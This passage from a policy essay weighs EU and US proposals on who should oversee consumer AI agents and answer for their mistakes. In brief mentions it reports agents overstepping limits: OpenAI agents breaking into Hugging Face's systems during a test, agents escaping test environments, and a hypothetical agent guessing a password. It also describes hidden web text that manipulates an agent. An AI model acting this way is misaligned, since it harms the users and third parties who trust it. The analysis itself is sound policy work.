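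The rule may also cover cases that nobody worries about. A supermarket's own assistant has an interest in selling the supermarket's products, so on a strict reading it could never restock a customer's fridge without asking, even if she wanted it to. And if nearly every purchase carried a fee, users would see the disclosure so often that they would soon stop noticing it.

#### What Article 26 leaves out

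Article 26 excludes financial services, so it probably wouldn't apply when Muse renewed someone's car insurance. Article 27 relaxes some of the duties to give information when both the buyer and the seller use automated systems. Sellers may not force consumers to use an agent, but they don't have to accept one, so Amazon could go on blocking Muse.

Article 26 is about buying, so it wouldn't help if Muse sent an offensive email to the school or deleted the family's photographs, since neither involves a contract. None of the duties that William Fry, CIOtrends and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describe would require Meta to monitor its agents, look for patterns of error or stop an agent that made mistakes. If the parent had told Muse never to ask, Meta could comply with Article 26 while Muse booked the wrong week for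 thousands of families.

The proposal's general ban on unfair practices might go further. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it covers conduct that falls short of the skill and care a trader should show consumers and is likely to distort their economic behaviour. If Meta knew that Muse often misread school emails and kept advertising it for school holidays, an authority could argue that Meta broke this ban. But the EU already has such a ban, and it would be hard to apply to a fault that Meta hadn't noticed.

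The proposal also leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law. William Fry points out that 27 legal systems would decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction.

#### Enforcement and progress

Any breach of Article 26 would count as an unfair practice in itself, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so an authority wouldn't have to show that a missing choice screen changed what anyone bought. National authorities would handle most cases. The Commission could investigate infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, representing two-thirds of the EU's population, and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Consumers, consumer organisations and competitors could also bring claims. A separate proposal would require non-EU sellers to appoint a representative in the EU.

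A claimant could ask a court to order disclosure of how an online practice works. That would help prove that Meta failed to make a disclosure, but a family with the wrong tickets would still have to identify a duty that Meta had broken.

The European Parliament and the Council haven't yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), written before the proposal appeared, gave the end of 2028 as the earliest likely date for entry into force. On that estimate, European users wouldn't get the choice on first use until late 2029 at the earliest.

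#### What critics say about the proposal

Consumer groups had already asked for rules on automated buying. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer organisation, complained that people often don't know that a chatbot or virtual assistant has made a contract for them, and called for explicit consent. Article 26 meets much of this demand, although a user who picks full autonomy consents only once and may then learn of purchases only from a bank statement. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, asked for clearer rules on AI contracting in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and raised the problem of systems that act unexpectedly. The proposal does little about unexpected actions because it leaves the contracts to national law.

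The proposal may also not cover manipulation of the agent. An airline could hide text on its page telling agents that only one cheap seat is left. Article 10 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, but here the airline would deceive the software, and the parent would see nothing false on the page. William Fry thinks the outcome under the general rules will depend on whether an agent's decision counts as the consumer's own. It would be odd if the decision didn't count, since the parent pays for the seat either way, but the drafters could add a sentence to make this clear.

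Academics disagree about how well the proposal handles agents. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, calls Articles 26 and 27 its most innovative part and says the disclosure rule should stop agents from becoming "double agents". The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work, so he has some stake in the idea. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether it will protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

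Some in industry question whether Europe needs another layer of regulation. The Commission can reply that one regulation would replace 27 national versions of the existing directive, which should simplify selling across borders. Industry has a stronger case on timing, since companies would have only a year to redesign their products.

### Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee. The draft would give people a right to have an agent act for them on large online platforms, meaning services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill as introduced has the same main parts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

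#### Access in return for duties

Platforms would have to provide an interface that lets agents do what their users can do, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Agent providers would have to register with the FTC before using it. They could vouch for themselves at first, and the FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

This would change the dispute between Amazon and Meta. Amazon could refuse Muse if Meta hadn't registered, if Muse repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if it failed Amazon's security standards. But Amazon would have to publish those standards and report each refusal under them to the FTC. The draft suggests giving Meta 14 days to fix the problem and lets it appeal to the FTC. Muse could no longer pass as its user, since the interface would check its identity.

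Registered agents would owe their users duties much like those of a trustee or a lawyer. An agent must:

- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising, profiling or sale;
- not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations;
- show the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to her on request;
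- not pass its authority to another company's agent unless she specifically allows it.

Booking the wrong flights would probably breach these duties. The parent asked for flights in the school holiday, so booking another week goes against her directions, and a prudent person would have checked the date on the email. Meta couldn't avoid the duties through its terms of service, because neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive them. Most other laws and proposals on consumer agents leave the family responsible for this kind of mistake.

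The booking might fall outside the bill, because few airlines, if any, have 50 million American customers in a month. The draft defines a covered agent by its authority to deal with a large platform, but several of the duties aren't limited to what the agent does on that platform. Muse might therefore owe the parent the same care on the airline's site if she had also authorised it to shop on Amazon. A court could easily read the draft more narrowly.

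#### How much supervision it would require

The draft comes closer to a duty to supervise than Article 26 does. Providers must take "reasonable measures" to ensure that their agents comply, and a pattern of violations counts against the provider. Meta could hardly meet that standard without checking how its agents behave, for example by logging the age of the email behind each booking. The limits on data use should allow such checks, since they are part of providing the service. The limits would probably stop Meta from using families' emails to train its next model.

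After a breach, the FTC could remove the provider from the registry, which would shut its agents out of the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could also seek fines and would count every affected user as a separate violation. A fault that made agents book 10,000 families' holidays for the wrong week would count as 10,000 violations. This corrects a weakness of ordinary lawsuits, which hardly any of those families would file.

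The families might not receive any of the money. The parent could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't divide losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent makes a mistake. Its example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than she expected. The draft would set up a working group on harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", but the group would cover only harm to businesses and the government.

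#### A household that registers with the FTC

The EU AI Act doesn't count a private user as a deployer, but Warner's draft defines an agent provider to include someone who runs an agent only for herself. If the parent installed OpenClaw on her laptop, she would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use Amazon's interface. She would also have to take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent met its duties to its user, who is the parent herself, and she couldn't waive that protection.

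The drafters probably included self-run agents to give people the right to connect them. Amazon would have to admit the parent's OpenClaw on the same terms as Muse, which is a benefit to her. The registration duty is harder to justify, since the FTC has little reason to evaluate an agent that one person runs on her own laptop. A simple fix would keep her right of access and limit her duties to keeping the platform and other people's data secure.

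#### Criticism and replies

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) argues that the technology for enforcing these duties doesn't exist yet. A provider can record what an agent did but can't reliably explain why, and when several agents work together it may be impossible to tell which one caused the harm. She also expects loyalty to be hard to judge. If Muse chose a more expensive fare with a better departure time, it may have misjudged what the parent cared about or favoured an airline that pays Meta, and it would be hard to tell which.

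As a partial reply, Goodman also argues that law can push technology forward if institutions can develop auditing methods and standards. The bill gives some of that work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some breaches can also be proved without explaining the agent's reasoning. The parent's instruction and the date on the booking would be enough to show that Muse got the week wrong.

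She also worries about the FTC, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss its commissioners. A president could then have some influence over which companies' agents stay on the registry. The right to appeal a platform's refusal doesn't solve this, since the appeal also goes to the FTC.

For industry, Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the bill could hurt business models that depend on advertising and profiling, and that compulsory interfaces could give attackers another way into platforms. The first effect is mostly intended, since Warner wants agents that don't work for advertisers. The security risk is more serious, and the bill only partly addresses it, by letting platforms set standards and revoke access. The bill also doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. A provider might avoid both registration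 and the duties by not using the official interface.

### The Hawley–Murphy AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced a bill that would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the people and companies behind agents. Amazon used this hacking law against Perplexity. The announcement came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

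MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would make an operator liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers. Murphy said company heads would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

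The bill addresses a gap in hacking law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws fit agents badly because they require a person who intended to break in, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. A company whose agent breaks into a server to finish a task may not have intended the break-in. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity makes the gap more of a problem for households, because it treats the user as the person who accesses a website. The bill would allow the same law to apply to the developer.

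The bill would not help a family whose agent booked the wrong tickets, because a mistaken booking isn't hacking. It would encourage developers to build safeguards only against hacking, which a household is more likely to suffer from a stranger's agent than from its own.

#### Private users as operators

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley wrote in the *Washington Post* that his plan would also "make users liable when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Neither account mentions an exception for private individuals.

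Suppose the parent asks OpenClaw to fetch the new term dates, and it guesses a password to get into the school's staff pages. She would probably not be liable if she had no reason to expect this. She would be much more likely to be liable if she had watched it guess a password the week before and left it running with the same instructions. That distinction seems fair, since on her own laptop she may be the only person who could have stopped it. But an ordinary user may not understand the agent's log, and a criminal law shouldn't require her to understand it as well as an engineer would.

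Developers of open-source agents may know that their software can hack, and anyone can delete the safeguards they build in. Volunteers who publish an agent could face more legal risk if safeguards that are so easy to remove don't count as "reasonable".

#### The dispute over blaming the maker

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares the bill to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison works for criminals who misuse a well-designed agent, but it fits poorly with the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's own agents broke in during a test without an outside criminal directing them. The bill would also make developers liable only if they lacked reasonable safeguards, which is closer to the ordinary rule for a carmaker that leaves out the locks.

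Critics also fear that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China. Republican senators also raised competition with China at the hearing, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Hawley answers that companies would train and develop agents more carefully if they knew they would have to pay for the damage.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents act so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail. He said companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems for this reason (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Reasonable safeguards would therefore have to include automated monitoring, and courts would have to decide how good it must be.

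RedState wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass so late in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress does not pass the two Senate bills by then, they will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 25 September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws, and that Congress should consider them only if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient. Zweifel-Keegan reports that he also objected to language that treats agents as people, because it can shield the companies behind them. Ferguson compared agents to tools, saying that nobody asks how to deal with a tool when it does what its user told it to.

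The FTC has backed this up with a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and agents that escaped their test environments. Ferguson also said "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

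Ferguson used to be more reluctant to punish developers. In 2024 he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, arguing that the agency shouldn't punish a company because other people might misuse a general-purpose product. The FTC later cancelled the settlement. His two positions are compatible if the company's own agent causes the harm, but it is unclear how he would treat a company whose customer told the agent to do the harmful act.

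That is the normal situation in a household. A bank instructs the agent that misleads its customer, but a parent instructs Muse herself, so if Muse books the wrong week, the comparison with a tool could be turned against her. The FTC would have a stronger case against Meta if Meta had exaggerated Muse's reliability, since that would be deception by Meta itself.

If there was no deception, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair. In Ferguson's account of the law, that requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid. Meta would reply that she could have avoided the injury by reading the dates. The evidence that users approve prompts without reading them would help the FTC, but the agency hasn't said whether it accepts that argument.

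Contracts between companies may leave a small agent provider to cover the losses. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A travel company that rented a model on such terms would answer to the FTC for what it told families about its agent, and would be unlikely to recover anything from the company whose model misread the email.

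Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can also enforce companies' public promises, such as the "morally binding" safety pledge that leading AI companies made at the White House in September. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed that pledge, saying the companies could stop feeling bound. FTC enforcement would give voluntary monitoring schemes some legal weight in the United States, but only for companies that had made such promises. If the parent ran OpenClaw with a downloaded model, she would have no company's promise to rely on, and under Ferguson's reasoning she would be the person who told the tool what to do.

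## Should the law name providers or platforms as overseers?

The proposals in Brussels and Washington would mostly place duties on the company that supplies an agent, but they cover different kinds of harm. For each case and law, the table shows who could see what the system was doing, who could stop it, who had a legal duty to act and who is responsible for the harm.

| Case or law | Who can see | Who can stop it | Who must act | Who answers for harm |
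|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights for the wrong week, under the EU AI Act | User and agent provider | Both | Nobody | Depends on contract and consumer law |
| Nanny applicants ranked by an agent | User and agent provider, but not the applicants | Both | Agent provider, from December 2027, if the agent is high-risk | Depends on discrimination law |
| Muse in the UK | User and Meta | Both; Meta for every user | Meta, on contract terms and personal data; its monitoring scheme is voluntary | Meta, if it misled users or its terms were unfair |
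| Rollback of GPT-4o | Users and OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI may have owed EU consumers a repair | OpenAI, at most for a repair or some money back |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, once the US government ordered it | Anthropic gave some customers partial refunds |
| Permissions in Android, Windows and Chrome | Platform sees access; user sees prompts | Both | Nobody | Largely untested |
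| Comet on Amazon | User and Perplexity; Amazon, if the agent identifies itself | All three | Nobody | Unsettled |
| Doubao phone | User and ByteDance | ByteDance and the apps | Nobody clearly | Untested |
| Order to keep deleted chats | OpenAI; the publishers, for a sample | Not at issue | OpenAI had to keep the logs | Not at issue |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI | OpenAI could close accounts | OpenAI had only its own policy | Unsettled |
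| Companion chatbots in New York and California | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, to the state and, in California, to injured users |
| Deleted photographs, under the Product Liability Directive | Agent provider | Agent provider | Nobody has to supervise | Agent provider, and model provider if its model was defective |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | User and agent provider | Both | Agent provider must offer choices and disclose conflicts | Agent provider for breaches; national law decides who bears mistakes |
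| AI AGENT Act (proposed) | Agent provider; user on request | Agent provider, platform and FTC | Agent provider | Agent provider, to the FTC |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Developer and operator | Both | Both, but only against hacking | Both |
| OpenClaw with a downloaded model | User | User | Nobody | User |

The company that runs a hosted system can nearly always observe and stop it. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within about five days, and ByteDance cut back the Doubao assistant within about a week, both without a court order. The law requires companies to act much less often. Legislators have imposed duties for specific dangers, such as those facing suicidal users of companion chatbots, and public authorities imposed them by order in the cases of Fable 5 and the deleted chats. No law now in force clearly requires anyone to look for ordinary mistakes by a household agent.

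Liability depends more on the kind of harm than on who had control. Meta could equally well stop an agent from deleting a photograph or making a mistaken booking, but under the Product Liability Directive it would probably have to pay only for the photograph.

The cases also differ in what the company knew. OpenAI's staff had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations and found them alarming, so a duty to act on known dangers might have made a difference. In the case of the family's flights, Meta's systems would have held the school's old email, but nobody at Meta would have known that anything was wrong, so the family needed a company that looked for faults. Most of the disagreement about naming an overseer concerns a duty to look for faults, because it costs more and is more intrusive than a duty to act on known dangers.

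### The case for a duty on suppliers

An agent's supplier can learn about the agent and improve it in ways that no household can. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive. Performance in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, however, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing in the first office evidently didn't reveal the problems in the second, which favours a duty that continues after release.

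A supplier can also correct every copy at once. Suppose that the 11 million people who downloaded Muse early on each got ten approval prompts a day (an invented number) and spent 20 seconds on each. They would spend about 220 million hours a year reading prompts, the working time of some 110,000 people. Most would stop reading instead, and some would then buy tickets for the wrong date. A small team at Meta could add a date check to every copy.

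The argument is strongest for people who don't use the agent. A customer who loses money can leave, and in one survey cited by Lewis Silkin, 60% of consumers said they would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake. People often don't do what they say in surveys, but even if they did, the threat of losing customers would only discourage mistakes that users notice and dislike. The parent might be pleased if her agent lies to the buyer of the family's old car, and she has little reason to care whether it keeps the school secretary's messages or ranks a nanny unfairly.

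Spier and Van Loo (2025) challenge the beliefs that market incentives are enough and that liability inevitably has a chilling effect. They argue that economics doesn't justify a broad liability shield for online platforms, because platforms can profit from bad actors and can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm. Their argument concerns platforms' liability for other people's conduct, and it should apply more easily to an agent provider, whose own product takes the actions.

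It assumes that monitoring works, though. Kolt (2026), who co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure built around inclusivity, visibility and liability. His doubt matters less for faults that are easy to record, since Meta can count cancelled bookings without understanding why the model trusted an old email. It matters a great deal for harm that nobody thought to measure, and legislators would be overstating what a statute can do if they claimed it would prevent all such harm.

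### Objections to a duty

#### Surveillance

CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), a paper on internet providers and websites, argued that gatekeeping duties force companies to monitor their users or limit what those users can do. An AI agent provider under such a duty would have much more to read than a website does, including mail from people who never chose to use the product.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the company has to look for. Meta could find most faults in Muse from aggregate counts, but it would have to read people's conversations to find a violent user. A statute could therefore require providers to look for faults in the agent's behaviour without requiring them to search for dangerous users.

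This only partly solves the problem. A provider that fears a penalty has a reason to keep full logs as proof of its diligence, and a court can then order it to hand them over. The statute, or a regulator's guidance, would have to specify which records are enough.

#### Private control over lawful conduct

A company with a legal duty to prevent harm might refuse to let its agent do lawful things, such as order wine, book a trip to a country with a travel warning or send a rude letter to a landlord. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) examines how regulators already get large firms to inspect other companies and punish violations. Van Loo thinks this practice is a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but that designing it badly would create a large area of "unaccountable authority".

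A provider's interests may also differ from its user's. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" because an agent may serve their aims as well as its user's. A safety duty could help such a company justify steering users for its own benefit. Meta, for example, might say that it was protecting the parent when it kept Muse away from a shop that paid no fee.

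Thompson (2015) gives a good reply in *Beyond Gatekeeping*, writing about companies that host online content. These companies decide what stays up whether or not the law gives them any responsibility. Exempting them from liability leaves those decisions unchecked and doesn't make the companies neutral. The same is true of companies that provide agents, since Claude Code's auto mode already blocks some actions that its users want.

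The objection doesn't rule out a duty, but it should affect how legislators write one. They could list the harms the duty covers, require the company to explain a refusal, and let the user overrule a refusal when only she would bear the risk.

#### Over-blocking

Thompson summarises Jonathan Zittrain's warnings that intermediaries facing liability would block too much, charge more or close. Providers could block too much even if the law set compensation at exactly the right level, because they would bear the whole cost of letting a bad payment through but hardly any of the cost of stopping a good one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mistaken payment costs the user €200 and a delay to a good payment costs her €2. She would want the agent to hold any payment with more than about a one in 100 chance of being a mistake. If the provider must repay the €200 but loses only €0.10 in goodwill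 when it delays a good payment, it would hold every payment with more than about a one in 2,000 chance of being a mistake.

Some providers would go further and turn away people who look risky. Huang's dissertation chapter on the economics of gatekeeping describes banks that left Caribbean countries rather than risk penalties for serving money launderers. People who already had too little access to banking lost more of it. An agent provider might similarly drop an elderly man with irregular payments, though he may need the agent more than most people do.

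Thompson's answer is to require responsible effort and forgive honest mistakes, as defamation law does for journalists. Huang likewise suggests lowering liability, or moving towards a negligence rule, where gatekeeping harms outsiders. Under a negligence rule, a provider that held payments above the one in 100 mark would avoid liability, so it would have little reason to hold the rest. This works only if a regulator or court can roughly define reasonable care, which is easier for payments than for emails. The objection is therefore strong against strict penalties but much weaker against a duty of care. Its supporters also rarely mention the opposite risk, that a provider that earns a fee on each purchase and doesn't pay for its mistakes has good reason to hold too few payments.

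#### Large firms and self-run agents

Monitoring has fixed costs. If a monitoring team costs €500,000 a year, Meta would spend less than five cents on each of 11 million users, while a travel company with 20,000 customers would spend €25 on each. In *Fueling Concentration*, Agranat and Gal (2025) study whether agent markets are likely to tip towards a few firms. They think the usual focus on access to data neglects this risk, which a costly monitoring duty could increase.

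Legislators could exempt small companies, but a family can lose as much through a small company's agent as through Meta's. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar criticism of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws place their main duties on large developers, so they may miss risks from very capable agents that smaller organisations develop or deploy. A better compromise might be to require small providers only to correct faults they learn of and warn affected customers, with the model provider supplying shared monitoring tools. The objection would still have some force, since even a light duty costs a small company more per customer than a large one.

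A duty on companies also can't reach someone who runs OpenClaw with a downloaded model. If hosted agents became more restrictive, some users would switch to running their own. Few households would, because running an agent takes skill and time, so the duty would still protect most families from ordinary mistakes. But people who want to defraud or threaten others have the strongest reason to switch, and the duty couldn't reach them once they did. Most measures that work by closing accounts have the same limit.

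#### A weaker role for the user

If the law makes the supplier responsible, users may pay less attention, and suppliers may take decisions away from them. Some scholars want to strengthen the user's position instead. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that checking every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing results in bulk catches some harm too late. They want the person who delegates the work to set the agent's rules, values and limits beforehand, including when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she should inspect what it did and improve the rules. Because she could take these precautions, they hold her morally answerable for what the agent does even if she wasn't at fault.

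Their main example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She uses it for work, so under the EU AI Act she would be a deployer, and she has good reason to spend an afternoon on the agent's rules. The parent could have protected herself by requiring Muse to ask before relying on a message more than six months old, but hardly anyone would think of that rule before making the mistake. A company that sees many families' mistakes could make it the default.

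Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in specifying the rules, translating them for the agent, complying with them and inspecting the results, and they locate responsibility differently for each. On that approach, the parent might be responsible for giving a vague instruction, but Meta would naturally be responsible if the agent ignored a clear one.

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that providers should limit what models can do, while the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences should decide whether it goes ahead. A provider that made these decisions would have "authority without consequence". Wang cites guidance from Singapore, Japan and the US standards agency NIST as support for leaving these decisions with organisations. The EU leans more towards providers, but even there they don't make the final decision about what a business does.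 Wang works for a company and defends an approval system from their own earlier work, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

Wang's reasoning would give the parent the final say on her flights, because she pays for them. But Wang has in mind a bank or hospital with policies, reviewers and an approval chain, and a household has no reviewers. The argument therefore supports her right to decide, but doesn't show that she should be the only one who checks. If she already approves permission prompts as readily as Claude Code users do, giving the supplier a duty to oversee the agent is also unlikely to make her much less vigilant. Those users reject plans much more often than prompts, which suggests that a law should focus more on protecting the user's power to set the agent's aims than on her approval of each step.

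### Kraakman's conditions

Most of these objections also arise for accountants, banks and employers, and lawyers have a test for deciding when such third parties should police others. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an auditor can by refusing to sign false accounts.

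Huang reduces Kraakman's conditions for a suitable gatekeeper to three. The party must be able to detect or stop the misconduct effectively, do so more cheaply than the state, and already have some incentive to do so. The last condition makes sense only as a matter of degree, because a company with every reason to prevent the harm would not need the threat of liability, and the state would have to spend a lot on policing a company with no reason to prevent it.

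The test is also hard to apply to agents because gatekeeper theory assumes that someone other than the gatekeeper is the wrongdoer. When Muse misreads an email, the parent has done nothing wrong, and Meta's own product has made the mistake.

#### The agent provider

For most harm, an agent provider that hosts its agent meets the conditions. It sees the agent's actions and can hold a payment or correct a fault for all users, more cheaply than a regulator or millions of users could. Its incentives are mixed in the way the test seems to require. Meta, for example, would lose customers if Muse were unreliable but might also earn fees on mistaken purchases.

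A test designed for bystanders needn't apply to Meta when Muse itself makes a mistake, because Meta is then more like an airline whose booking system fails than an auditor with a dishonest client. The test is more useful when a criminal hides instructions in an email or a user sets an agent to cheat strangers. Meta could block many known attacks and close the user's account, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account, so a provider is a much less effective gatekeeper against determined users than against faults.

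#### The model provider

A model provider that rents out its model can repair a fault in it for every agent at once. But it can't judge a particular booking, and cutting off a careless travel company would also cut off all of that company's customers. The provider therefore doesn't meet the cost condition for supervising individual actions.

The model provider may also have little incentive to oversee agents if its contracts make business customers pay for the AI's mistakes. This is a reason to give it a legal duty to deal with faults in the model, which only it can repair.

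#### The host platform

A phone, browser or app store can easily and reliably cut off an agent's access to the device, but it can't check whether a purchase is right, and it has little effect on an agent that works in the cloud.

Huang recounts that Enron's auditors failed partly because they earned money from the company they were supposed to check, which made them too lenient. A platform that sells its own assistant has an incentive to be too strict, because it gains when it turns a rival away. Liability for the agents it admits would give it another reason to turn rivals away. A platform therefore meets the test for controlling access to the device but not for judging what an agent does there.

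#### When several companies could have acted

Tuch (2010), in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, studies the gaps that arise when several firms each check part of a transaction. He compares the firms to people who jointly cause one injury and suggests reforms that would compel them to cooperate. But Huang reports a risk that firms sharing strict liability may each leave the work to the others.

Household agents have both problems. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the tools an agent calls often come from companies that are neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act. If a flight-search tool returned last year's school holidays, its maker would have no role under the Act. This "many hands" problem is a good reason to name one company as the first to act, even when others share the blame.

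### Four ways to write the law

| Design | Flights for the wrong week | Fault in a rented model | OpenClaw with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the agent provider alone | Provider must look for the pattern, correct it and warn users | Provider must act but may be unable to repair the model | No effect |
| Backup duty on the model provider after notice | Same, if the agent provider has the main duty | Model provider must investigate once someone reports the fault | No effect |
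| Platform must supply a stop control and logs | User can check and halt the agent, but nobody does it for her | Same | Works if the user keeps the controls on |
| Liability without a duty | Provider pays only if the law covers lost money | Both companies may have to pay | Usually nobody pays except the user |

#### A duty on the agent provider alone

The agent provider is the company the household knows. Lewis Silkin reports that respondents in the UK regulators' research favoured sharing responsibility along the supply chain while keeping a simple way for consumers to complain. Naming a single company fits the preference for simple complaints. The travel company that rents its model could meet much of the duty without changing the model, for instance by comparing dates in its own software before it pays. But it could do little about a model that revealed other people's data.

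A duty also needs someone to enforce it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units. METR, which studies mainly one set of risks from agents, employs 30 people. METR pays $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles, while the AI Office pays $52,000 to $109,000 for senior ones. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to be able to see how agents behave on an ongoing basis, instead of relying on reports that companies file mostly before launch.

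Private checkers might take on some of this work. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a working paper on auditors, law firms and newer companies that help businesses confirm they comply with AI rules. The paper rejects strict liability for these checkers and proposes transparency and governance rules instead. But if Meta chose and paid its own checker, the checker would face the same conflict of interest as Enron's auditors.

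#### A backup duty on the model provider

Thompson limits his proposal to intermediaries that actually know about the content in question. A similar limit suits model providers. Once the travel company, a user or a regulator reported a fault, the model provider would have to investigate, reply by a deadline, and either repair the model or tell its customers how to work around the problem. It would have to cut off access only in an emergency. This also deals with the temptation not to look for faults, because the provider would learn about them from the reports.

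Notices work poorly when a fault affects many companies but each sees only a few cases. Suppose a model causes one wrong booking in 10,000, and 200 small companies each make 5,000 bookings a month with it. Each company would see one case every two months on average and probably blame the customer, but together they would have 100 cases a month. The model provider would therefore have to collect reports from all its customers and look for patterns in them. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest something similar for the EU, where the AI Office or another central body would pool the information that companies already have to provide.

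#### A stop control and logs from the platform

Respondents in the UK research called clear "off" switches essential, and some asked for traceable logs. A platform could supply both without deciding what an agent may buy. The log would show which agent used which app and when, and the switch would immediately end the agent's access. This is the only one of the four designs that helps someone who runs her own agent, since the operating system can restrict OpenClaw even if no company can recall it. She could turn the restriction off, but a copy hijacked by a criminal couldn't easily do so.

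The stop control would also have to work on cloud agents. Removing Muse's app would leave the agent running, so the control would need to withdraw Muse's permission to use the parent's mail and wallet, and the companies that run those services would have to cooperate.

A wider duty on platforms would be harder to reconcile with competition law. In the think-tank briefing *The DMA Compliance Trap*, Năsulea and Năsulea (2026) argue that opening Android's deepest features to rival AI services conflicts with the Cyber Resilience Act. If Google were also responsible for every agent it admitted, that argument would be much stronger, and Google would have a legal excuse to admit fewer. Goodman hopes that independent agents will help people avoid manipulative designs and find better deals, which they can't do if the platforms they are meant to challenge keep them out. A limited duty would avoid most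 of this problem because Google could apply the same switch and log to Gemini and its rivals.

#### Liability without a duty

Lawmakers could also leave supervision to the companies and make them pay for any resulting harm. This approach doesn't require rules on how providers monitor agents, or a large regulator. But the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so lawmakers there would first have to extend it to mistaken purchases.

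Even then, the incentive depends on how many people claim. The hypothetical agent described earlier makes wrong bookings that cost its users €12 million a year, and its provider could prevent half of that loss with €1 million of checks. If everyone claimed, the checks would save the provider €6 million in compensation. If one family in ten claimed, they would save only €600,000, which is less than they cost. The checks are worth buying only if more than about one family in six claims. A consumer association that sued on behalf of all the families could make them worth buying, and so could a fine that counts every affected user, as under Warner's bill.

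Liability can also discourage a provider from warning customers, and higher payments would make this worse. A provider that expects to pay for wrong bookings has good reason to correct the fault, but warning families who already hold the tickets would invite claims. Some of those families could still change their flights if they knew. Without a duty to warn them, the provider might correct the fault quietly and hope that few complain.
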